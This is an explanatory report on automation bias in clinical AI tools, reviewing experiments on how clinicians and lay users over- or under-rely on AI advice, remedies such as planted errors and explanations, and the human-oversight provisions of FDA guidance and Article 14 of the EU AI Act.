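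Results with clinicians are less encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the tool's took no longer, but they agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the experiments by Pesapane's team and by Xu and colleagues, answering first did little to improve accuracy.

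Answering first can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance, which does more harm as the system improves. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If answering first raises the share of the system's errors that users catch from 20% to 40%, they correct one more error. If it also raises the share of correct advice they reject from 1% to 3%, they add about two errors, for a net increase of about one.

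Another remedy is to let trainees see the system fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people running a simulated plant. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the system could be wrong. Those who had seen failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always enough. Manzey and colleagues' later experiment with engineering students supports this finding. The remedy takes a little training time. Nobody knows whether the effect would persist through months of correct advice, because these experiments lasted only hours.

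Warnings alone look weaker. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI system. Of these suggestions, 27% were wrong. Before starting, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both. None of the videos significantly changed their errors. Overall, radiologists gave the right rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The seven groups averaged only 13 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit.

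Hospitals could also plant known errors among the system's real advice, much as airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. This is still largely a proposal for medical advice, but it would directly measure the catch rate, the share of planted errors that staff notice. If ten radiologists each saw ten planted errors in a month and together caught 70 of the 100, the hospital would know the group's catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Each radiologist would have ten extra cases to read, and the software would have to remove each planted error before anyone acted on it. The hospital should also count needless recalls, because in Wolfe's search experiments bursts of frequent targets helped people but also raised false alarms.

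Ibrahim and colleagues propose further measures, including extra clicks, disclaimers and systems that express doubt in words. A radiologist who has to make an extra click a hundred times a day may soon do it without thinking.

### When explanations help

An explanation helps most when checking it is easier than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system displayed its route, since checking a route is easier than finding one. Explanations that were hard to follow reduced over-reliance less. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money, which fits the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

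A heat map on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but it does not make the system's suggestion easy to check, because the radiologist still has to do the original task of deciding whether the tissue there is cancerous. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heat map and others a heat map with a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Neither significantly reduced errors. The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

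Written explanations can also be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A user may check the stated reasons, find them sensible and accept a wrong answer. The plain-language explanations in the mole experiment misled the public in much this way.

Source documents let users check a system's output. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants could click to open two documents that the system had drawn on. They found these documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the system was right or wrong. But they used them less when the system also gave a written explanation, so an explanation can reduce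 the checking it is meant to support.

Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim because, in pilot sessions without a time limit, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the system. A clinic that wants staff to read the evidence has to allow time for it, and may lose much of the time the system was supposed to save.

Confidence scores are quicker to read. In their fact-checking experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that a three-level "stoplight" helped people about as much as an exact probability. A score is useful only if it is accurate for the cases at hand. The researchers had adjusted theirs using the same set of statements that participants judged, but a hospital's patients may differ from those the system's maker used to adjust its scores.

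### Keeping skills in use

Scheduled work without the system could preserve people's skills, and there is experimental evidence that it could also keep them alert. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while flying a simulator. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

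The amount of unaided work needed to preserve a skill over years is less clear. If CADe caused the Polish endoscopists' unaided detection to fall, alternating days with and without CADe was not enough to prevent the decline.

Unaided work also has a downside for patients. If CADe adds 4.9 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, as in the US veterans' hospitals, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten would mean finding adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000. Radiologists can avoid this by practising unaided on old images with known answers. Endoscopists can practise spotting polyps on recorded video, but not handling the camera.

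### Limits for users who cannot check

Telling people to check the advice is a weak remedy even when they can do so. In the study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, most of the medical students followed the false alerts, even though the researchers had told them to believe the built-in drug reference over the alert. Every student received the same instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

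Telling users to be critical of the software can do harm if they have no way to check its answers. Suppose a nurse who cannot read X-rays tries to be critical by rejecting one in ten of the software's answers at random. If the software is right 95% of the time, the nurse's accuracy falls to 86%, because almost all the rejected answers were right. The clinic has to give the nurse another source of evidence, such as a second test or a colleague on the phone, or restrict what the nurse uses the software for.

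One restriction limits which patients are eligible, and it works best when staff can apply it without specialist knowledge. Staff can apply IDx-DR's limits this way because the limits depend only on the patient's age and medical history. A rule that excluded patients with "unusual" retinas would require expertise the clinic lacks.

The software can also withhold a result, as IDx-DR does when it cannot analyze an image. But an image-quality check will not necessarily flag a clear picture of a disease that was not in the software's training data. The IDx-DR trial tested the eligibility rules, image check and staff training together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

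Mandatory referral protects patients from errors that neither the user nor the software detects, but it can add many hospital journeys. Suppose the night clinic sees 200 patients a year with unexplained chest pain, four of whom have a collapsed lung. Software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% would miss one collapsed lung about every five years. Sending all 200 patients to hospital would prevent that miss but require about 186 extra journeys a year. The rule might still be worthwhile, because chest pain has other dangerous causes that the software does not check for. A narrower rule would reduce the number of journeys by referring only patients with a warning sign the nurse can measure, such as low oxygen.

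The effect of supervision also depends on who starts it. The Swedish primary care doctors got the right answer whenever they asked a cardiologist about a heart trace, but they left 36 other errors uncorrected. Supervisors who wait for questions hear only about cases that worry someone, so they should also review a sample of the rest. Coaching may have helped Penda's clinical officers, but Penda improved its tool at about the same time, so the coaching's separate effect is unknown.

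### A less accurate system, or no person

Dell'Acqua suggests that an employer may sometimes do better with a less accurate system, because it keeps people alert. Collins would instead remove people from simple prediction tasks.

To justify the less accurate system, researchers would have to assign similar specialists to better and worse systems for months and count every wrong final decision, including those caused by rejecting good advice. Replacing a 95% accurate system with a 90% accurate one doubles the system's errors, so users who caught 20% of the first system's errors would have to catch more than 60% of the second's to make fewer wrong decisions overall. Dell'Acqua's borderline result with recruiters is much weaker evidence than this. The worse system would also have to work better than planted errors, which might keep people alert without exposing patients to extra wrong advice.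 For users who cannot check the advice at all, a less accurate system only adds errors.

To justify removing the specialist, researchers would have to compare the system alone with the system and specialist together, on the same patients and against a reliable diagnosis. They would need enough unusual cases to find errors that a specialist would have caught, and would have to weigh errors by the harm they do. An employer would then have to keep auditing the system. In a sample of 300 patients the system had cleared, an auditor should find about three errors if 1% of clearances are wrong and about nine if the rate has risen to 3%. That difference is usually large enough to notice.

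Agarwal and colleagues tested versions of both ideas on lay fact-checkers. The loss of effort was too small to justify giving people vaguer advice. The system alone was more accurate than people with its advice when it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and people were more accurate in between. The best policy was a compromise that let the system decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the system's estimate on the remaining cases added almost nothing.

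The experiment does not show that a hospital should divide its work the same way. The researchers counted all mistakes equally, and participants learned the right answer after every statement, feedback that doctors rarely get. Specialists who saw only the uncertain cases might also become less familiar with ordinary ones, and so less able to audit the system.

### US rules on intended use and independent review

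US law regulates a medical device according to its intended use. Makers need the FDA's permission to sell many kinds of device for a particular use, but doctors may generally use a lawfully sold device for something else. The law therefore restricts makers more than users. For example, the FDA issued a reminder when it suspected that stroke teams were treating alerts as diagnoses.

Some decision-support software is not legally a device at all. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the agency explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

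1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

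Software that reads X-rays, colonoscopy video or heart traces does not meet the first condition for the exemption, so it remains a medical device regardless of who uses it. Many drug-interaction alerts can qualify.

The fourth condition is aimed at over-reliance. The FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and design it to flag missing data. The agency does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules on some software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them on software that predicts an event within 24 hours. National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could cover many health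 care settings.

People can review the basis for advice and still miss an error, as some of Manzey's students did. The FDA notes that some makers may need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the agency's January changes allow more products onto the market without its prior review. Hospitals may have to do this user testing themselves for those products.

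The FDA's guidance also separates users by whether they are health care professionals, rather than by whether they can check the software's advice. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device. A "health care professional" is anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists. A nurse and a cardiologist therefore fall into the same category, even if only one of them can judge the advice. The FDA partly makes up for this in its examples, where it expects the intended professional to have enough time and training to understand the evidence.

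### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

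Human oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and robustness (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). This is close to the job that Bainbridge thought people did badly, catching the few errors left by a machine that is usually right. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the warning videos made no significant difference to radiologists. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on makers and gives too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A maker that warns radiologists about over-reliance still can't reduce their workload, which the hospital controls.

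When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This is the only case in which the article requires an actual check, and it does not cover medical advice.

The article also covers more scope creep than the FDA's guidance, because it requires oversight to address "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. A maker that sells X-ray software to small clinics could probably foresee that nurses would use it alone at night.

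None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must write similar requirements into separate rules that apply by the later date. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs X-ray software in 2027 might therefore never come under Article 14. The regulation also softened a duty on employers, who must now take measures to help staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

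| Rule | What it does about complacency | What it does about scope creep |
|---|---|---|
| **US device law** | Little directly | Ties the maker's permission to an intended use, but leaves doctors free to go beyond it |
| **FDA's independent-review condition** | Asks makers to give professionals the means to check | Asks makers to name the intended users and patients |
| **Article 14 of the EU AI Act** | Requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias and override the system | Covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee |

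Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators cannot enforce rules on over-reliance without a precise way to measure it. A regulator could ask what share of errors planted in a system's output its intended users catch, both before the product goes on sale and after a year of use. For users who cannot check the output, the regulator could instead ask how many errors reach patients when those users follow the system's instructions, which the IDx-DR trial measured.
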